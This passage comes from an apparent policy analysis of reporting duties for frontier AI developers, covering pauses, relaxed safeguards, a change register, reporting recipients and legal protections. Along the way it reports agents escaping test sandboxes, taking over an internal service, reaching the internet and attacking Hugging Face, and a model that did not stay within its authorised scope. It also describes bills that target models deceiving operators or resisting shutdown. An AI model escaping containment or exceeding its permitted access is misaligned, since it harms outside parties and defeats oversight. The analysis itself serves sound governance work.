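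| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | OpenAI announcement, 18 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments for several weeks | Anthropic post, 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after it had stopped one training run | OpenAI report, by 25 September |
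| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | *Wall Street Journal* report, 28 September |

The companies announced most of these pauses themselves, but they chose the timing and the amount of detail. News reports also disagreed about the reason for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A two-sentence report from OpenAI to a regulator could have resolved the disagreement.

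The shelved release is the best argument for a separate duty to report pauses. Reuters, citing the *Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If all those tests stayed inside their sandboxes, there may have been no incident or near miss to report. Yet the company considered the results serious enough to hold back a flagship product, and other developers training similar models would have good reason to want to know why.

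A pause is also easier to identify than most safety events. Somebody orders it on a particular day, and the developer does not need to decide whether an agent's behaviour was "significant" or whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". Judging by the five entries above, there would be few reports. The main limitation is that they would cover only problems that managers took seriously enough to order a pause. OpenAI did not stop its evaluation after the alert of 27 June, so a duty to report pauses would have produced no report then. The duty might have applied to the interruption that followed the takeover of 5 July, but only if it covered evaluations and stops of about two days.

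### Would a duty to report discourage pauses?

A manager who is unsure whether to halt a training run already has to weigh the cost of idle computers and a delayed product. If halting also means a report to a regulator, and perhaps questions from lawyers and investors, the manager may let the run continue. Reactor shutdowns are a poor guide here because many are automatic, so nobody can avoid the report by hesitating, whereas a months-long training run stops mainly because a person decides to stop it.

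This worry is serious, but it applies mostly to pauses that follow no other reportable event. If an agent has broken into another company's systems, the developer should have to report that whether or not it pauses work. Pausing then adds almost nothing to its legal burden and may make the report look better. Lawmakers can encourage pausing further by making a prompt pause a reason for leniency and having developers that did not pause explain why.

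Precautionary pauses should require less reporting. Suppose researchers see a worrying trend in a model's test results and want to stop for a week to study it. Nothing has gone wrong, and if they had to file a formal report within three days, they could well decide to carry on. It would be enough for the developer to state in confidence, in one line of its next quarterly summary, what it stopped, why, and what it wanted to see before restarting. Only a long pause or a cancelled release would call for its own report.

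There is little evidence on how companies would react. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses when the incidents behind them were already public and a pause made them look responsible. That is weak evidence that they would announce a pause that revealed a problem the public didn't know about. The public learned from a newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Companies could also disguise a safety pause as a technical one, since large training runs often stop because of faulty hardware. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to see the internal order to stop and the messages that led to it.

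## Should it be reported when a safeguard is relaxed?

Developers decide when to relax a safeguard, so they can report it before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with a break-in. Current law requires little of this early reporting. California and the EU require developers to disclose changes to their published safety frameworks, but usually let them keep exceptions for a single test, customer or product launch private.

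Developers relax safeguards in four main ways:

- They weaken a public commitment, for example by dropping a promise to pause.
- They switch off a safeguard for a test.
- They give selected customers or a government a version with fewer safeguards.
- They depart from their framework in practice and leave the text as it was.

### Weaker public commitments

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet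 make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also says in its announcement that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave no clear answer either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic doubts, too, that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

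The argument about competitors is coherent, but it could justify relaxing almost any safeguard as long as one rival is less careful. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Outsiders could debate this because Anthropic published the change and its reasons.

OpenAI made room for a similar retreat a year earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into "High", which significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical", which create a new kind of risk. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

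- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would raise the danger to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and that experts were split over the new framework. The promise to acknowledge a change is in effect a small voluntary reporting duty, but it has no deadline, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

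KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, but the two documents above largely support its finding for Anthropic and OpenAI.

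Some relaxations are much easier to miss. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard in ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that it first activated that month. Before the amendment, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Afterward, it didn't cover any sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer promised that its security would stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its list of versions.

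### What developers must disclose when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text in AGORA lets the developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

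In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and must keep their reports on individual models up to date. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it can skip the update if the models' capabilities have not materially changed. Weakening a filter doesn't change a model's capabilities, so the AI Office would be told only if OpenAI decided that the change undermined the case for accepting the risk.

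A larger gap in California's 30-day duty is that the promises that attract the most attention can be in documents SB 53 doesn't cover. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known *Preparedness Framework*, as the framework the act requires. Anthropic also has a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published before the act took effect, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to justify dropping the pledge to pause.

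*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that the law ensures companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, Anthropic abandoned its best-known safety commitment. It did so openly and at length, but this openness was apparently voluntary.

The deadline also runs from the change, so a developer could raise a risk threshold on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday and explain the change at the end of the month. The duty applies only to changes in the text of the framework, so a company whose framework promises just "appropriate" filters can weaken them without triggering it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises the duty more broadly, as one to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which could suggest that a change in practice starts the period.

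### Filters switched off for a test

OpenAI switched off its cybersecurity filters for the July 2026 evaluation to measure accurately what its models could do. Suppose a model can break into 60 of 100 practice systems, but a filter stops 55 of those attacks. Testers who leave the filter on will record five successes and may conclude that the model is fairly harmless. But a criminal who gets past the filter, or a spy who steals the model, could use it to break into all 60 systems.

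The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. OpenAI treats even those results as a lower bound, since outsiders may later find ways to draw out more capability. Turning filters off is a normal part of a good evaluation, so reporting it each time would give a regulator very little useful information.

The regulator should instead want to know what protects outsiders while the filter is off. According to KQED, the sandbox in the July evaluation had one permitted connection to the outside, through an internal service. Once the filters were off, the safety of every company on the internet depended heavily on that connection. OpenAI accepts that this was too little. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now believes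 frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape so it can find weaknesses first.

Existing disclosure duties largely don't cover decisions to relax a safeguard. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can give a testing firm a version with reduced safeguards without publishing a report.

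### Fewer safeguards for selected customers

Filters block some people who have good reasons to ask. A vaccine researcher's questions can resemble a poisoner's, and a bank's security team needs to find the same software flaws as a thief. Anthropic therefore exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. In plans published in 2024, it said it would examine a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed use, and treat this vetting as a substitute for the safeguards it relaxed. In its framework, OpenAI similarly counts trust in particular customers as a kind of safeguard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI has made its GPT-5.6-cyber model less restricted for trusted security researchers.

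Limiting who can use a model can also be a safeguard. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Each time Anthropic later gave more organisations access, it relaxed this safeguard a little.

These programmes are probably worth their risks, because defenders would otherwise work with weaker tools than some attackers. But a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or lose a password. An authority would learn more from one notice per programme, followed by regular figures, than from a report on every customer. The notice, sent when the programme starts, would state which safeguards the company removes and how it vets applicants. The figures would show how many organisations have access and how many lost it for misuse.

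Governments are a special case because they can put pressure on a developer. In February 2026 the Department of War pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, even though it risked losing military work. The public knows about these limits because the two sides argued in the open. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, SB 53 would probably not have required it to tell anyone. The act requires developers to publish only the "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

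### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged but not follow it. The first public accusation of this kind under SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research on its own initiative.

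OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led rankings of autonomous work. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect measures.

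The text of the *Preparedness Framework* supports the Midas Project more than OpenAI, but not completely. The rule for High cyber ability requires safeguards against a misaligned model and contains no reference to autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears beside the rule, where OpenAI explains why the ability is dangerous. A reader would normally apply the rule as written. However, the rule applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so the Midas Project would have to show that OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, not just that it released the model publicly.

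If the *Frontier Governance Framework* was already OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, departing from the *Preparedness Framework* might not violate the act's requirement that developers comply with their official framework. OpenAI did not raise this point in the reply that Nolan reports. The act separately bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

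California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public since. The case therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, but it shows how a company can change what a rule means in practice through a document about a single product. If OpenAI read the rule correctly, the document clarified it, but otherwise OpenAI relaxed the rule without publishing a new framework.

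In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed minor lapses of its own, including completing one round of evaluations three days late. In the same update it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The motive is reasonable, but a small breach still led to a looser rule.

Anthropic's current policy goes further. The company is to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards and departures from them, including temporary ones, in risk reports it publishes every three to six months. This is close to a public record of relaxations, but Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, usually reports it afterwards, and could drop the practice in the next version of the policy.

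### A register of changes

A law could turn this practice into a duty by borrowing from section 50.59 of the nuclear rules, under which a reactor's operator makes minor changes alone and asks the regulator about major ones. An AI version could have four steps:

1. **Entry.** Before a change takes effect, the manager who approves it records the safeguard, the models affected, the reason, the end date and whatever will replace the safeguard.
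2. **Screening.** The developer asks whether the change weakens a published commitment or a safeguard that its latest risk assessment relies on. If it does neither, the entry stays in the company's files, where an inspector can read it.
3. **Evaluation.** Otherwise, someone outside the team that wants the change answers four questions in writing. Would a single further failure now be enough for the model to harm outsiders? Could the model fail in a way that the risk assessment does not cover? Would new people or systems gain access to a dangerous ability? Does the change weaken a published commitment, raise a risk threshold or alter how the developer measures it?
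4. **Notice.** If any answer is yes, the developer notifies the authority a fixed time beforehand, for example five working days. If every answer is no, it adds one line to a quarterly summary.

In an urgent case, the developer could relax the safeguard first and report it within a day. For example, a hospital under cyberattack might need a less restricted model that night.

Four of the eight criteria in section 50.59 are about whether a change more than minimally increases the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. A developer could not judge this reliably for AI safeguards because their failure rates are unknown, so the questions above mostly concern facts that an inspector can check. The design also differs from section 50.59 in that it requires notice rather than permission. The authority could not refuse a change, but it could still ask difficult questions about it,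 and managers may think harder about decisions that carry their names.

| Change | Reason for the result | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter replaces an old one and blocks at least as much | Nothing becomes weaker | Nothing, unless it inspects the files |
| Test with filters off, on monitored machines with no outside connection | Several barriers remain | One line in the quarterly summary |
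| OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation with filters off | A single failure could expose outsiders | Notice beforehand |
| Less restricted cyber model for vetted researchers | New people gain a dangerous ability | One notice for the programme, then regular figures |
| OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex | It arguably weakens a published commitment | Notice before the release |
| Anthropic's 2024 move to evaluations every six months | It alters how the developer measures risk | Notice beforehand |
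| Anthropic's 2025 footnote on insiders | It weakens a published commitment | Notice beforehand |
| Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause | It weakens a published commitment | Notice beforehand |

### The register and the July evaluation

In OpenAI's case, the entry would have recorded that the filters were off and that the sandbox was the main replacement. The answer to the first question would have had to be yes, because agents that got through the permitted connection would have been on the internet with no filter to stop an attack. One notice could have covered every run with the same models and environment, however many there were.

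The notice might not have achieved much, because an official who read it in June would have seen a routine test with a plausible safeguard. The register would have been more useful if each entry lapsed as soon as a safeguard it relied on failed. After agents took over an internal service on Sunday 5 July, OpenAI would then have had to explain in writing why the sandbox could now hold them, and could not have resumed the evaluations until it did. If it had sent a new notice on Monday, a wait of five working days would have postponed the restart until 13 July. The agents could not have reached the internet on 8 July or attacked Hugging Face from 11 July, as they did.

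They might have done the same a week later unless somebody had used the delay to improve the isolation. The procedure also depends on an honest and competent answer to the first question. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen no need to stop the evaluation after an alert in June, and they might have been just as lenient about the rebuilt sandbox. Nuclear operators also screen their own changes, but resident inspectors can check their work. An AI regulator would at least need the right to read a sample of the changes that a developer had classed as minor.

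The extra work should be modest. OpenAI says it already requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, so many of the written answers should exist in some form.

### Frameworks that need to change

Companies may object that a register would prevent changes to frameworks that have to improve. OpenAI's framework dates largely from 2023, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had also tightened its practice in a way nobody would want to delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a new monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

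The register would delay only changes that relax a safeguard, because only those require notice, and a few days is a short wait. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and some of the changes made the policy stricter, such as giving its independent trustees a say in choosing outside reviewers.

Revisions that weaken some safeguards and strengthen others are harder to judge. Anthropic's Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause but added regular risk reports and, for some models, outside review. Anthropic could reasonably argue that it was an improvement overall. The developer should have to list each weakened part separately and then make its case for the whole revision. Separate listing matters most when a model is close to a limit. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it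 has specified adequate safeguards. A rewrite of the framework at that point could specify the safeguards or weaken the duty to halt, and a long one could do both.

### Vague promises

A more serious objection is that a register would reward vague commitments, because a company that promises nothing specific has nothing to relax. SB 53 may already push developers toward vagueness by making their frameworks binding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the act's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

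OpenAI's two documents are consistent with this worry. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework* lists particular safeguards for a model with High cyber ability. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the state can enforce, mostly commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures. OpenAI gives a different reason for the split, which is that its voluntary framework uses its own definitions of risk and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. Both explanations could be true.

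The best reply is to measure relaxation against what the developer does. If a developer decides to allow a kind of request that its filters blocked last month, it has relaxed a safeguard, regardless of the commitments in its framework. The screening step therefore refers to safeguards in the risk assessment as well as to published commitments. But a developer could make its risk assessments vaguer too, or have few safeguards to begin with. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by approving each plant's limits themselves. An AI law could at least list the subjects that every framework must cover in detail, such as isolation during tests, filters for biological and cyber requests, and the conditions for release. Ziosi and her co-authors note that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

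### Keeping the register from attackers

A public register would help criminals. If an entry stated that a company had loosened its filter for a group of customers until Friday, they would know whose passwords to steal and when, so developers should file most entries confidentially. California could use the channel through which large developers already send the emergency office their summaries of internal risks. Only staff who need the information may read those summaries.

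Confidential filing reduces the danger, but the office that receives the reports becomes a new target because it holds a list of every developer's temporary weaknesses. It is safest to send the office very little. A developer can report, for example, that a cyber filter will be off for an internal test and that two other barriers remain, without naming the machines or describing the barriers. The developer can keep the detailed evaluation on site for inspectors to read.

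Secrecy also means that if the office misjudges an entry or never reads it, no researcher or journalist can point out the mistake. The office could publish the number of major and minor changes each year, which would help a little, and release individual entries once the safeguard was back in place and any weakness repaired.

Developers should publish changes to their public commitments. Customers, employees and lawmakers may have relied on the old promise, and an attacker gains little from learning that a company no longer intends to pause. The developer could post the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons, before the change takes effect instead of up to 30 days later.

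## Who should receive reports, and what protects those who report?

A developer will write different reports for a prosecutor, a safety researcher and a competitor. Any promise about how others may use a report also affects what it contains. Proposals for AI differ widely on who should receive reports and how they may be used.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which they drew from nine American industries:

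- **Goal:** learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them.
- **Participants:** who files reports (developers, employees, users or victims) and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** safety, where the AI system harms others; security, where others attack the system; or rights, where it violates civil liberties, for example.
- **Stage:** a hazard, a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or mandatory.
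- **Anonymity:** open, confidential (the recipient knows who reported but keeps it secret) or anonymous.
- **Follow-up:** sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action.

A reporting system meant to hold companies accountable needs a recipient that can punish them. Few companies will volunteer reports to such a recipient, so reporting usually has to be mandatory. In the nine industries, regulators generally run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run systems meant for learning. A regulator may also have a reason not to look for incidents, because a long list of them can make its oversight look poor.

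A neutral recipient is not enough to make companies join a reporting system and stay in it. NASA is the usual model of a neutral recipient, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined the confidential reporting system it runs for American railways. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Channels run by the industry

Frontier developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Under the Forum's 2025 agreement, members may use what they learn from each other only for safety and security purposes, such as improving filters or planning evaluations. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's use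 unclear.

The summer of 2026 tested this channel. OpenAI's staff noticed in May that agents had accessed the internet without authorisation, but Anthropic, also a Forum member, began searching its own records only after OpenAI's announcement in July. Either OpenAI sent no warning through the Forum, or its warning did not prompt Anthropic to search.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has proposed a broader exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), mainly for security incidents. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who compared it with NASA's system in his CircleID essay, notes that participating organisations would run it, while governments and standards bodies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, who is also a former UN official, wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident and distribute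 the lessons. Whoever defines an incident also decides what the exchange will leave out, and companies have an interest in a narrow definition.

Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making their lessons public. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and the company involved would not decide alone whether publication is safe. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer companies that prefer to say nothing, he replied that it would at least provide a common system of record. Such a system would help companies that already want to share, but it gives the others no reason to join.

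### Proposals for a government recipient

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends combining three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public and journalists would have a separate channel. A single federal framework would set minimum requirements, which different agencies could adapt. CSET bases its proposal partly on healthcare, where voluntary systems missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

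*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a narrower system. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

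This definition is attractive because it covers a failed safeguard before anyone is hurt. If the argument relies on a filter that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and researchers find that it blocks only 70 per cent, the developer has to report this. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega says it could extend to internal ones. As written, it would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on an unreleased model.

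Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a similar role. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in June, would require developers to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days if a model appeared to be trying to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist being shut down. Developers would also have to report newly discovered dangerous abilities and near misses that only luck prevented from becoming worse. Of all the federal proposals, this bill comes closest to requiring a report every time a constraint is tested. Read literally, it covers failed attempts too, so it could produce a very large number of reports.

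Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill borrows California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury condition from two of them. A developer would have 72 hours to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets this as covering every escape from a sandbox. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the institute is asking the sponsors to do so. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill was still before House committees in September.

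Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated privately, would also send incident reports to Commerce. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department could not halt a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge. Developers might be more candid with an office that cannot stop their products, but having to go to a judge would slow an emergency response. Anthropic has an interest here, because Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

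| Design | Who reports to whom | Events | Duty | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to each other | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous abilities | Voluntary | Use the information for safety purposes |
| SAFE | Participating organisations to each other | Mainly security incidents | Voluntary | Publish some findings |
| CSET | Companies, individuals and the public to an outside body | Incidents in any sector | Mixed | Have an independent agency investigate |
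| Ortega | Developers to a national security agency | Anything that weakens the safety argument | Mandatory | Examine the model and require fixes |
| Moran's bill | Developers to Commerce | Attempts to evade control, thefts, dangerous abilities, lucky escapes | Mandatory | Demand records; fine up to $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and the public to Commerce | California's four, two without the injury condition | Mandatory for developers | Suspend a model in an emergency; the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million a day |
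| Anthropic's draft | Developers to Commerce | Major safety incidents | Mandatory | Ask a judge to halt a model |

Other bills name different departments. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes one that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down or slow a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy test models for the likelihood of serious incidents.

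Commerce is a reasonable choice because its standards institute, NIST, already has technical staff who study frontier models. But it would not separate voluntary reporting from enforcement as well as NASA and the FAA do. If NIST received voluntary reports and another Commerce office enforced mandatory reporting, both would answer to the same Secretary. Developers would need a legal rule, not just an assurance, that NIST would not pass their voluntary reports to the enforcement office.

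### Three kinds of protection

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and deletes a clinic's appointment records. A week earlier, an engineer had warned that the sandbox was faulty, and her manager had ignored her. Other developers would learn most from a report that includes the warning, but the company's lawyers would want to leave it out. A law could reassure them in three ways, separately or together:

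- Under a penalty waiver, the regulator would not fine the developer for the escape. The clinic could still sue and might obtain the report as evidence.
- Under a bar on use in court, the clinic could sue but would have to rely on other evidence, such as its own logs or the engineer's emails.
- Under confidentiality, the authority would keep the report secret and publish only the general lesson. This would protect the company's reputation, but a court might still order disclosure.

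Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from use in lawsuits. However, the physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, and a company's legal department may reason differently from a doctor.

A simple calculation shows what a company would consider if it cared only about money. Suppose the clinic and others harmed by the agent have claims worth $20 million. Without protection, reporting exposes the developer to the full amount. With a bar on use in court, some victims lack the evidence to win, and it expects to pay only $2 million. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it pays $20 million plus the fine. Reporting is cheaper when the chance of discovery is higher than:

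cost after reporting ÷ (20 million + fine)

| Rule | Cost after reporting | Cost if discovered | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, no protection | $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
| $1 million fine, bar on use in court | $2 million | $21 million | 10% |
| $100 million fine, no protection | $20 million | $120 million | 17% |
| $100 million fine, bar on use in court | $2 million | $120 million | 2% |

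A company like this would report only if it were almost certain to be caught, if the fine were as low as California's. Protection changes that, but it saves the developer $18 million that victims would otherwise receive in compensation. A larger fine achieves most of the same effect without reducing that compensation. The FRONTIER Act's fines accumulate daily, so hiding an incident for 100 days could cost up to $100 million. But heavy fines for concealing known incidents also give companies a reason not to look for them, so larger fines only work alongside a duty to keep and search records.

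### When protection shields negligence

Moran's bill offers the broadest protection. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer. They could still use it to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could use evidence obtained independently of the report.

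The exception for independent evidence would probably cause disputes. If prosecutors found the engineer's emails after reading about her warning in the report, the developer could argue that the report had led them to the emails. The ban on using reports "to regulate" is also risky, because Commerce might learn from ten reports that a common type of sandbox is unsafe, then face a legal challenge when it tried to prohibit that sandbox.

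The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting section keeps reports confidential and limits who may read them, but has no comparable ban on their use in court. Neither bill's reporting section requires the developer to tell the clinic what happened. A law that protects reports should require this, because a victim who doesn't know who caused the damage cannot gather independent evidence.

A reader of Accascina's essay doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies. The comparison with pilots is weak. A pilot who reports a misheard instruction is usually describing their own mistake, which could have killed them too. A company's incident may result from a decision to save money at other people's risk, and the company can gain by repeating that decision. But firms may keep fewer records if they get no protection. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that they do so when they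 fear the records will end up in court.

The best compromise is to protect a developer's analysis of an event but not the facts. The developer would have to state what the agent did, when, and whom it affected, and courts and regulators could use that statement. A separate account of the causes, including ignored warnings, could not be used in damages suits. American aviation law is similar in that courts can hear the factual findings of NTSB investigators but not the board's conclusions about probable cause. The protection should end if the developer lies, reports late without good reason or fails to fix a problem it has already reported. The underlying emails should remain available as evidence, so that a company could not hide its negligence by describing it in a report.

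Employees need stronger protection than their employer does. An engineer who admits that she misconfigured a sandbox is much more like the pilot than the company is, and punishing her would teach her colleagues to keep quiet.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody has good evidence on how AI companies would respond. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect it.

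### How much goes unreported

Evidence from hospitals shows how much a reporting system can miss. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' medical records with hospitals' internal incident systems. The systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff had not recognised 62 per cent of all the harmful events as reportable. Another 25 per cent were of kinds that staff normally reported but had not reported that time.

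Fear of punishment therefore cannot explain most of the gap, and legal protection alone would not close it. Similarly, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff saw warning signs that did not fit the company's usual incident categories. Clear definitions and worked examples might produce more reports than a safe harbour would.

Vague or badly drafted rules are also easier to evade. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers avoided giving documents to the American road safety regulator by denying that problems were defects or related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

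Reporting systems can capture most events. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91 per cent reached the FAA's reporting systems. The reports came through one main system and at least ten others, and air traffic staff filed some of them. Unlike private tests of unreleased AI models, though, these collisions often have several witnesses.

### How to check that developers report

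GovAI's other recommendations address this problem. The first step is to specify which records developers must keep. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in in August, which would have been impossible if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. A useful record would include the agent's instructions, actions and network connections, the model version and any alerts. Storage is cheap. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned averaged 100 kilobytes each, storing all of them (about 48 terabytes) would cost roughly $1,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping customers' conversations raises privacy problems, so a long retention period should apply mainly to training and internal tests.

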